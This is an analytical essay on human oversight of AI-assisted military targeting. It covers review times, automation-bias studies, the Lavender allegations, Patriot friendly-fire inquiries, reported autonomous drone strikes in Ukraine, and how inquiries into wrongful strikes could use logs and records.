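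Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the American directive in 2023, accepts decisions of this kind. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) describes the Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic when too many missiles arrive at once. He also imagines a missile that uses AI to find an enemy aircraft after launch, when nobody can recall it. In both cases, he says the commander who authorised the force and the operator who started the weapon exercise human judgement. He regards an autonomous tank as much harder to justify because it could meet so many kinds of target. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, similarly thinks such weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he wants a human to make lethal decisions in close combat on the ground.

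Sometimes an officer launches a weapon without realising it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. ARI recounts that the army then kept its launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. Later a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The system had already selected a target, and the order caused it to fire at another friendly aircraft. The safeguard failed because the director either did not know that the order would do this or forgot it under pressure.

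### Two standards for human involvement

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", allows both kinds of decision. Horowitz interprets it as requiring an accountable person to make an informed decision before force is used. On this reading, the officer who launches the missile must understand how it finds aircraft and where it might go wrong, but does not have to see the aircraft it hits.

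The main objection is that nobody has said how much judgement is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for repeating the ambiguous phrase from 2012, and the Arms Control Association also noted that the new text did not explain it. Another weakness is that the directive requires weapons to be "designed to allow" this judgement, and a weapon could meet that requirement even if the officer using it exercised none. The directive's separate duty to use "appropriate care" does apply to the officer, but "appropriate" is undefined there too.

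"Meaningful human control" usually requires more, in that the people responsible must understand the weapon and be able to influence each use of it. According to The Cove, 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement to the Geneva experts in September 2025. Australia did not join them. Britain calls for "appropriate human oversight" in its rulebook, while its wider policy describes meaningful human control as achieved through human involvement that suits the context.

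Horowitz objects, much as Wood does, that many ordinary weapons would fail this test. Nobody supervises an unguided shell in flight, and crews cannot call back many guided missiles. Supporters can reply that limits set beforehand on targets, area and running time are also a form of control. That reply would bring the two standards much closer, but they would still differ over a weapon whose user had set sensible limits without understanding how it chose targets.

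Neither phrase settles how long a person who approves every recommendation should have for each one.

### Ninety seconds or twenty

One analyst who receives 40 recommendations an hour has 90 seconds for each. At 180 an hour, the analyst has 20 seconds. The table uses assumed times for each check, and an army would have to time its own analysts:

| Check | Seconds | Possible in 90 seconds? | Possible in 20 seconds? |
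|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label, the probability and any warning | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Look at the vehicle in the live video | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Compare altitude, snow and location with the limits | 10 | Yes | No |
| Replay the last few minutes at high speed | 20 | Yes | No |
| Look for people and buildings nearby | 10 | Yes | No |
| Ask a second source what the vehicle is | 30 | Only if the source can already see it | No |
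| Decide and record a reason | 5 | Yes | Yes |

In 20 seconds, an analyst can catch an obvious mistake, such as a school bus in clear view, but cannot find out whether the lorry has just left a farm. That may be enough time to decide which vehicles to keep watching, but not to nominate one. In snow, it is not even enough to get the required confirmation of the vehicle from another source.

Ninety seconds is also only an average, and some vehicles take much longer, which leaves less time for the rest. If 4 of the 40 need ten minutes each, 20 minutes of the hour remain for the other 36, or about 33 seconds each. The recommendations will also arrive in bunches, for example when a convoy comes into view.

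The number of analysts needed for r recommendations an hour, at t seconds each, is:

n = rt / 3600

Reviewing 180 vehicles an hour at 90 seconds each takes 4.5 analysts. If analysts review for only 45 minutes of each hour, so that they can rest and talk to one another, the unit needs six. If they nominate one vehicle in ten, the major receives 18 an hour and has 200 seconds to judge both identity and proportionality for each.

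A major without six analysts can search a shorter stretch of road or tell the analysts to drop recommendations they cannot check. Raising the threshold would also reduce the number of recommendations, but the recogniser would miss more military vehicles. The unit will miss some targets with any of these options. It will also miss targets if the major keeps the pace and shortens the review, because tired analysts reject real ones too. The shorter review also makes strikes on civilians more likely.

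ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. It cites research, including a study of drivers in automated cars, in which people could hardly grasp a situation in under three seconds and gained little after about seven. The operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds. Five seconds might be enough to stop an attack on an aircraft the operator already knew to be friendly, but it would be too short to identify a distant lorry. ARI calls the rule a minimum and says that operators also need training, a suitable display and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

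### How readily people accept a machine's answer

More time helps only if people use it to check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment on this bias in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The experiment dates from 2022, before chatbots were common, but Horowitz and Kahn have since argued that the general public would respond in much the same way today.

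After five practice rounds, each person saw ten aircraft in partly hidden pictures and had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity may therefore make people more willing to rely on a machine, which is a reason to be wary of very short training courses. But Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, including switches to the right answer, so these percentages measure reliance rather than error.

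A later experiment looked at future officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the results were:

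| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to a right AI answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the second row look low partly because the AI was right in many of those rounds. When it was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and members of the public about an 18% chance, according to the study's statistical model, which adjusts for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds.

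Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to accept good advice from a machine, but its total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice. That would produce about 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the table. If the total does include rounds in which they agreed, true aversion was much less common than 44%.

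The cadets did respond to information about testing. Across all rounds, they switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not. This information made almost no difference to the younger members of the public. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants test records to reach users, although the cadets had read only a one-sentence description.

West Point selects its students as well as training them, so the experiment can't show that the training caused the difference. It also doesn't show how an officer would behave in the eighth hour of a shift, because the cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about twelve minutes, and no lives depended on their answers. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If version 2.4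 of the recogniser were right 95% of the time, analysts might miss a larger share of its mistakes than they do now. A unit could test this by mixing recordings of known civilian vehicles into the queue and counting how many its analysts accept, as long as the software removes those vehicles before anyone can nominate them.

People can also do harm by rejecting a machine's correct advice. In Kahn and colleagues' account of the USS Vincennes, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the crew overruled it. A commander who only told analysts to distrust the software would leave them unprepared for this kind of error.

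### Lavender

The best-known allegation of nominal human approval concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They described software that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, according to a book about such systems by an Israeli intelligence commander.

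Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% had a connection to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

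That check could not detect what he described as the most common error. Militants often gave their phones to a son, a brother or another man, and the army then bombed that man at home with his family. An officer who listened for a male voice would have approved him as a target even with 20 minutes for the check instead of 20 seconds.

The figure of 90% was also less informative than it sounds, because the army reportedly kept changing what it measured. Officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and the software then marked police and civil defence workers. A test at one threshold does not establish the error rate at a lower one. Someone who had worked with the data scientists said they had labelled civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives" in the training data. The size of the sample was a smaller problem. If it contained 300 people, the true rate at that time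 was probably between 86% and 93%. Even if the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, it would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, which is not a count of people killed.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told the Guardian that they do not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. They called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. According to a longer IDF explanation (2024, updated October 2026), analysts must examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. The IDF say that appearing in the database is never sufficient on its own. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observed that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology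 to produce targets on a large scale.

A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, supports parts of both accounts. Its sources said vetting a recommendation from Lavender or a related system, Gospel, took between three minutes and five hours. They also said the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. In some cases poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male. Three people told the Post that Lavender did score people, which is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement.

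Kahn and colleagues cite the Post to conclude that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, which seems too strong. The Post's figures make it unlikely that every review took 20 seconds, but its account of the male-only check suggests that some were very short. Also, the officers described what people did, while the IDF's denial deals mostly with what its rules required, and a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't prove that one took place on a particular night.

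The officers' account also needs to be treated with care, because they were few and anonymous and did not fully agree. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, yet the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists at about the end of that period. The number of civilian deaths also depended on decisions people made without Lavender. Two sources said the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and several described a preference for attacking targets at home. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and does not carry out any it expects to cause excessive civilian harm.

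If the officers' description is accurate even for part of the war, an army can have a person approve targets and still get almost no protection from that person's judgement. Automation bias was reportedly not the only cause, since superiors had told officers to treat the output much like an order and "shouted" at them for more targets. Better training for individual officers would not have fixed that. The case doesn't establish that every quick approval is worthless, or that review at that scale was impossible. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. They had other work, but spending an hour on each of 37,000 names would have taken about 123 hours per soldier, or roughly ten 12-hour shifts.

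### Procedures a unit could try

The Cove's author concludes that an army needs a written procedure whichever account of Lavender is right. The article offers five drafts for Australian units to adapt. They are suggestions for discussion and not official doctrine:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data. The commander repeats each item before authorising a strike.
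- Staff flag a recommendation if the training data is of unknown origin, an ally supplied it, or someone has recently updated the model. A flag leads to more documentation and a later review, but does not stop the strike.
- A second officer must agree if the expected civilian harm is above a set level or the recommendation comes from an ally.
- The legal officer asks five questions, about evidence independent of the AI, proportionality, the source of the data, Australian rules of engagement, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
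- After each strike that began with an AI recommendation, the unit records the model, the score, the checks and any flags. Its headquarters collects these records to look for patterns.

The second officer is probably the most useful of these before an attack, provided they form a view before hearing the first officer's. The legal officer's last question is also clever, because it may bring out a doubt nobody has had time to mention. Reading details aloud takes perhaps ten seconds, but a tired crew could soon recite them without thinking.

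The flag is too weak for the recogniser. When the company installs a new version, the unit should do more than fill in an extra form. It could require a second source for every vehicle until analysts have tested the update. The drafts also don't limit the pace of work. A unit could follow all five and still give one analyst 180 recommendations an hour, so the commander should add a maximum number per analyst and say who switches off the feed when the queue exceeds it.

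### When waiting costs lives

Every check takes time, and an enemy can use that time to kill people. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told the Post that the faster Israel can find and remove enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer casualties it will cause. ARI wants a minimum time for decisions but accepts that the side that understands and acts faster has an advantage. It also points out that a weapon that must wait for approval may be useless once the enemy jams its radio link.

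The claim about shorter wars is difficult to test because nobody can rerun a war at a slower pace. It also holds only if the extra targets are the right ones, since striking a hundred farm lorries in a day does not shorten a war.

US Central Command said it struck more than a thousand targets within 24 hours in the war with Iran, and credited AI-assisted systems for the pace. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that people cannot verify targets fast enough for a thousand strikes a day. Whether they can depends on how many people are checking and when they started. Planners may have studied many of those targets for months, and 250 analysts working eight hours each could spend two hours on every one. The worry is more serious if AI also leads militaries to employ fewer people. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit whose twenty staff,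 using the Maven targeting system, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. Twenty people working twelve-hour shifts would have about 14 minutes for each of a thousand targets, and they would have to fit all their other work into that time.

The major on the January road often has better evidence in the most urgent cases, because an analyst can see a raised rack of rockets without relying on the recogniser's label. The major could let analysts send those cases straight to the command post and hold the rest for the full check.

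When a missile is approaching a ship, the crew may have only a few seconds, which is too little time to verify anything useful. The captain therefore has to decide beforehand whether to allow automatic fire, in which directions and for how long, and has to know where friendly and civilian aircraft are before giving the order.

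## Investigating an engagement that went wrong

An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or damages objects the operators did not mean to target. Investigators first have to establish who or what the weapon hit. They need to visit the site and speak to survivors, relatives and hospital staff, because no software log records who was sitting in a vehicle. How much they can then learn about the cause depends largely on the records the unit saved before anyone knew there would be an inquiry.

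### From the impact back to the order

For a strike that began with the recogniser, an inquiry could proceed like this:

1. Copy the logs from the ground station, the drone, the weapon and the radio network on the same day. Take the ground station out of service so that nobody installs an update over the evidence.
2. Establish which version was running by comparing the hash of its model file with the development records, and note the threshold and other settings.
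3. Replay the saved video through that same file and see whether it produces the same label. Then change one thing at a time, such as the software version or the snow on the vehicle.
4. Compare what the analyst saw with what the software computed.
5. Trace each decision to a person, including decisions made months earlier about data, tests and training.

Investigators can easily forget to compare the computer's calculations with what the screen showed. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers in the Patriot air-defence system display their conclusions to the crew as icons. An investigator would need the calculations to tell how doubtful a classification was, and a record of the icons to know what the crew saw.

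The unit must have saved the following for all this to work:

| What to save | What investigators can do with it |
|---|---|
| The video exactly as the model received it, with altitude, position and camera settings | Replay the event |
| The model file's hash, the threshold and other settings | Rule out a wrong version or an altered setting |
| Every score, label and warning, including those for vehicles marked civilian | See whether the software treated similar vehicles differently |
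| A recording of the analyst's screen | Learn what the analyst could have noticed |
| Log-ins, clicks and the length of the queue | Work out how long each person had |
| Radio traffic, chat messages, orders and legal advice | Establish what people asked and what others told them |
| The weapon's launch, path and impact | Distinguish a wrong target from a missile that missed |

Video takes up most of the storage space. At 4 megabits per second, a full day comes to about 43 gigabytes, which is easy to store in a ground station but harder in a small drone. The recorders' clocks also have to be synchronised. If the screen recorder's clock runs two minutes ahead of the radio log's, the major may appear to have authorised a strike before the analyst proposed it.

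Someone might also alter the log afterwards. A common protection is to give each entry a code that depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is a function that turns any text into a short code. Changing one entry changes every later code, so investigators can detect the alteration. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the codes to hide a change, so the unit should send the latest one to another headquarters every hour.

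### A strike in snow

Take the earlier example of the strike on a snowy road that destroyed a lorry carrying animal feed and killed three civilians. Suppose the inquiry assembles this log:

| Time | Entry | Whose work it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 07:50:12 | The major signs for the one-page summary of version 2.3, which requires a second source in snow | Commander |
| 13:41:07 | The recogniser gives a lorry a score of 0.83 and labels it "military". The drone is at 3,140 metres | Data team |
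| 13:41:08 | The screen shows "Military 83%". No altitude warning appears | Tester |
| 13:41:25 | The analyst nominates the lorry. Eleven other recommendations are waiting | Operator |
| 13:42:02 | The second drone's crew report that they are eight minutes away | Commander |
| 13:42:40 | The major asks by radio whether the lorry is confirmed. The analyst replies that the system has it at 83% | Operator and commander |
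| 13:43:15 | The major authorises the strike | Commander |
| 13:44:50 | The missile hits the lorry | |

Engineers replay the video, and version 2.3 again scores the lorry 0.83, while version 2.2 scores it 0.41. The update therefore introduced the error, and the development records show that nine in ten vehicles in the new winter images were military. If retraining with more civilian lorries lowers the score again, the data team's choice of images is very probably the cause. But the team had disclosed both the imbalance and the resulting errors, so the inquiry also has to find out who decided that they were acceptable.

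The drone was above its 3,000-metre limit, and the software should have warned the analyst. Nobody had tested that warning in version 2.3, so investigators can trace this entry to the test lead and to Lieutenant Colonel Ives, who approved the update with that row of the test record blank. If a similar lorry filmed from 2,900 metres scores 0.82, height was not the problem with the label, although a warning might still have made the analyst more careful.

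The analyst nominated the lorry after 17 seconds, without a second source. But the entry records eleven recommendations waiting, so whoever set the pace of work shares the blame. The screen was also misleading, because it showed the score as a percentage although fewer than half the vehicles marked military on this road are military.

The log entries about the major are the most damaging. The major had signed for the warning, had heard that a better view was eight minutes away, and authorised the strike 35 seconds after asking the analyst. The log contains no sign that the lorry was about to attack anyone.

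Even so, the log cannot establish what the major meant by "confirmed". The major may have thought the second drone had arrived and that 83% was its crew's assessment, or may have known that only the software had identified the lorry and gone ahead anyway. The log entries would be identical in both cases, but legal liability depends heavily on which is true. Investigators have to interview the major, whose memory may by then have changed to fit the outcome. They should also ask who else was in the room, because the log would not record a senior officer urging the major to hurry. Someone still has to judge whether the major should have waited for the second drone.

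### When evidence is missing

The recogniser runs in a ground station, so its records survive the strike. A drone that carries its own software and explodes on impact usually destroys them. It could transmit a few lines of text before it hits, such as the model version, the chosen target and the score, but jamming may block this. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the lawyer who wants new rules for these weapons, argues that on jammed missions nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. He is right about a drone whose memory is destroyed, but investigators may still learn a good deal from an unexploded drone of the same batch and from the instructions its operators loaded before launch.

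Replaying the inputs may also give a slightly different answer. Computers round numbers as they add them, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order each time. With seven significant digits, 1,000,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000,000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,000,001. Differences this small hardly matter to a score of 0.83, but they could push a score of 0.8001 below the threshold of 0.80. Investigators should replay a borderline case many times, report the range, and treat the score logged on the day as the better evidence of what happened. A language model that picks its words partly at random can vary much more, so the unit has to save the text the model produced at the time.

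A supplier may refuse to cooperate. If the army holds the model file, investigators can still run the model, though they can't inspect the training images. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, investigators may have nothing to replay. To guard against this, an army can require access in the contract and have a third party keep a sealed copy of every version it uses.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

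Official inquiries into two accidents during the invasion of Iraq show how much investigators can establish from partial evidence. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot missile system's computer classifies objects on radar, and its crew can fire based on that classification.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. As the jet began its descent, Patriot's computer misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of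 engagement allowed.

The RAF board had the jet's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. It named eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side:

- The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, so they were very broad.
- The rules of engagement did not do enough to stop a crew mistaking a friendly aircraft for such a missile.
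- Trainers had taught the crew to react fast and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.
- Nobody had loaded one of the sets of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.

The other factors were a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display; flight routes planned without regard to the Patriot batteries; and misleading instructions about flying without the equipment. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed if the Patriot crew had waited to fire.

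*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the crew that fired. Nobody faced charges or discipline. The British defence minister Caplin (2004), however, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier, after the computers mistook his jet for a ballistic missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the inquiry found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. This was the shootdown in which a tactical director ordered launchers made "ready" without meaning to fire. *Investigation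 Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the findings took more than 20 months to appear because the head of Central Command had asked for a review. A spokeswoman did not know how that review had ended, so it is unclear whether anyone was disciplined. White's father, an air force veteran, said that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

Two wider studies looked beyond the crews. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, considered Patriot's performance against Iraqi missiles a substantial success. It also described a largely automatic system whose operators were trained to trust its software, in a war with some 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. American Patriots wrongly attacked two aircraft, which was about one in 20,000 flights but two of their eleven engagements, or 18%. As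 with the recogniser on a mostly civilian road, a low error rate produced a large share of wrong targets because real ones were rare.

The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the identification equipment, which had already performed badly in many exercises. It recommended giving operators more control, but admitted that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. A reporter embedded with Patriot units during the war told CBS News that operators saw false missiles on their screens and wondered whether they were real.

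The most useful explanation came from the Army Research Laboratory. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Patriot training base at Fort Bliss, asked how the army had got into a position where such accidents could happen, rather than for another dissection of the crews' actions. The laboratory's team read the inquiry files, interviewed staff and watched crews train. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the information never reached crew training or procedures. The army also put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Its own inquiry board had called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

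Hawley traced the shootdowns to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and warned against blaming the operators too much. That seems fair, because the crews were much like an officer who never received the warning about snow. His explanation also spread responsibility across so many people, some of whom had probably moved on, that no published finding held any individual accountable. The team found the old test results because someone had kept the test reports, since a log of the engagement alone would not have included them.

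### A swarm near Bakhmut

The evidence is much thinner for what may be the first killing of soldiers by fully autonomous drones. On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published an account of the test by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten quadcopters towards the front and switched them to a "Terminator mode". The drones then searched a set area and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target.

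According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that nobody had a video feed or any other link to the drones after launch, and that his company has not repeated the trial. The evidence for the deaths comes from after the attack. In the Ukrainian news report *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, Сизов (2026) reports that the developers said wrecked equipment and dead Russian soldiers lay in the area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts the death toll at two or more.

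The evidence that AI was involved is therefore mainly the word of a man whose company supplied the technology and who may gain from the publicity. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), a German report, presents it as a manufacturer's claim, and Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, adds "if accurate". The account is plausible, since the technology existed by then. But artillery or human-piloted drones could also explain bodies on a contested front line, and the public reports cite no flight log or wreckage that would settle the question.

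It is also unclear who authorised the test, what the software treated as a target, and whether any of the dead were wounded or trying to surrender. Attacking such soldiers would be unlawful, and an officer without video could not have known whether any were there. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones saw would be killed. If that accurately describes the instructions, an investigator could learn more from the orders for the test than from the drones.

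### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators had physical evidence in the case of the Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Most of what the public knows comes from Kramer's (2026) reporting for the New York Times.

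Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives evidence that these drones, a cheap type called the Molniya, worked without a pilot. They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together that day, and none transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside them, which cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs, and said it had not sold them in Russia and could not trace devices that third parties resold. The memory was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code for recognising different kinds of target.

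The chip alone would prove little. A Ukrainian defence adviser said the day after the attack that Russia was adding AI to ordinary Molniyas on every front, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). In many drones, such software only follows a target that a person has already picked. The missing antennas are stronger evidence, because without a link nobody could have chosen the final target in flight, and the target code is stronger still. Earlier claims about another Russian drone, the V2U, depended more on its behaviour in battle, from which CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) inferred that it selected targets independently.

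Some of the evidence comes from other drones, however. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two drones that had stayed largely intact, but the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. It is reasonable to assume that drones in the same campaign carried the same software, but an outside expert would want to examine the fatal one.

This evidence does not fully support the headline of Katola (2026), *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. The drone hit a wall before it reached any tank, so the immediate failure was probably in navigation, and its software may not yet have picked a target. Nobody outside Russia has established who launched it, who wrote the target list, what tests they ran or whether they had considered the people nearby. Ukrainian experts could learn what the drone was built to attack only because its makers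 had left the memory readable. A more careful army would encrypt it, and then only that army's own investigators could read the evidence.

### Who should investigate

By early December 2026, no armed force appeared to have published a full inquiry into a strike that year in which critics alleged AI-assisted targeting. A recent US Navy inquiry gives some idea of how long one might take. The cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, and the Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025 (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment*, 2025). The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some systemic.

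The chain of command has to act first because it controls the logs and can stop the next strike. If version 2.3 has just mistaken a lorry for a military vehicle, other units need a warning that evening. But the officers in charge may have set the pace of work or skipped the training, which would give them a reason to end the inquiry once it has found fault with the analyst. The Patriot cases suggest that the question matters as much as the investigator. Vane was a senior officer in the branch under scrutiny, but his broad question still revealed more about its failings than the announcement about the Tornado did.

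An independent body can better examine the commanders, if it can demand records and has engineers who can replay a model. Independence can be partial. The Defense Science Board's task force included people from defence companies and took a briefing from Raytheon, which makes Patriot. They knew the system well, but relatives might have had more trust in a panel without such ties.

Only a court can convict, and it can compel testimony and test it by cross-examination. But a court considers particular charges against particular people, and may never examine the training course or the winter images. Witnesses also say less when they expect a prosecution. British service inquiries into deaths and serious injuries aim instead to understand the circumstances and prevent a recurrence, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry (SI)* (2013). An army could keep inquiry interviews separate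 from a criminal case while giving prosecutors the same machine logs, since the prospect of a trial does not affect what the logs record.

Investigators may also need help from another country. The RAF board acknowledged that its account of the Tornado's loss would have been less accurate without the US Army's help. When an American A-10 attacked a British vehicle that same month, Britain delayed its own inquiry to wait for the American report, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. An enemy will usually offer no help. In Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), the security specialist Matthew Rosenquist writes about Zaporizhzhia and calls for international rules that include an agreed authority to investigate such incidents. That authority would have helped at Zaporizhzhia only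 if Russia had accepted it and handed over its records.

### Secrecy and the families

Armed forces have the same good reason to keep parts of an engagement log secret as they do for development records. An enemy would gain most from knowing which targets the software misses. False alarms are usually less useful, but an enemy who knew that the software misidentified snow-covered farm lorries as targets might park some where a strike would cause an outcry.

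Different levels of access can meet most of this concern. Investigators, judges and a lawyer for the victims can see the whole record if they have clearance, in closed session if necessary. Allied officers who use the same software need to know about the fault and the conditions that trigger it. Relatives and the public can receive a summary, and someone outside the chain of command should check that details were left out to protect secrets and not to protect anyone's reputation.

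The Tornado summary suggests this is feasible. Britain published it 14 months after the shootdown, while Patriot was still in service. It disclosed that the classification criteria were too broad, that codes were missing and that the jet's identification equipment could fail without the crew knowing. The summary on White's death revealed only that soldiers had broken procedures, so his family and other pilots could not use it to learn what had gone wrong.

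In the feed lorry case, the army could publish three facts without revealing a camera's range or a drone's route: the software was known to mislabel civilian lorries in snow, the unit had orders to find a second source, and the major authorised the strike nearly seven minutes before that source was due to arrive.
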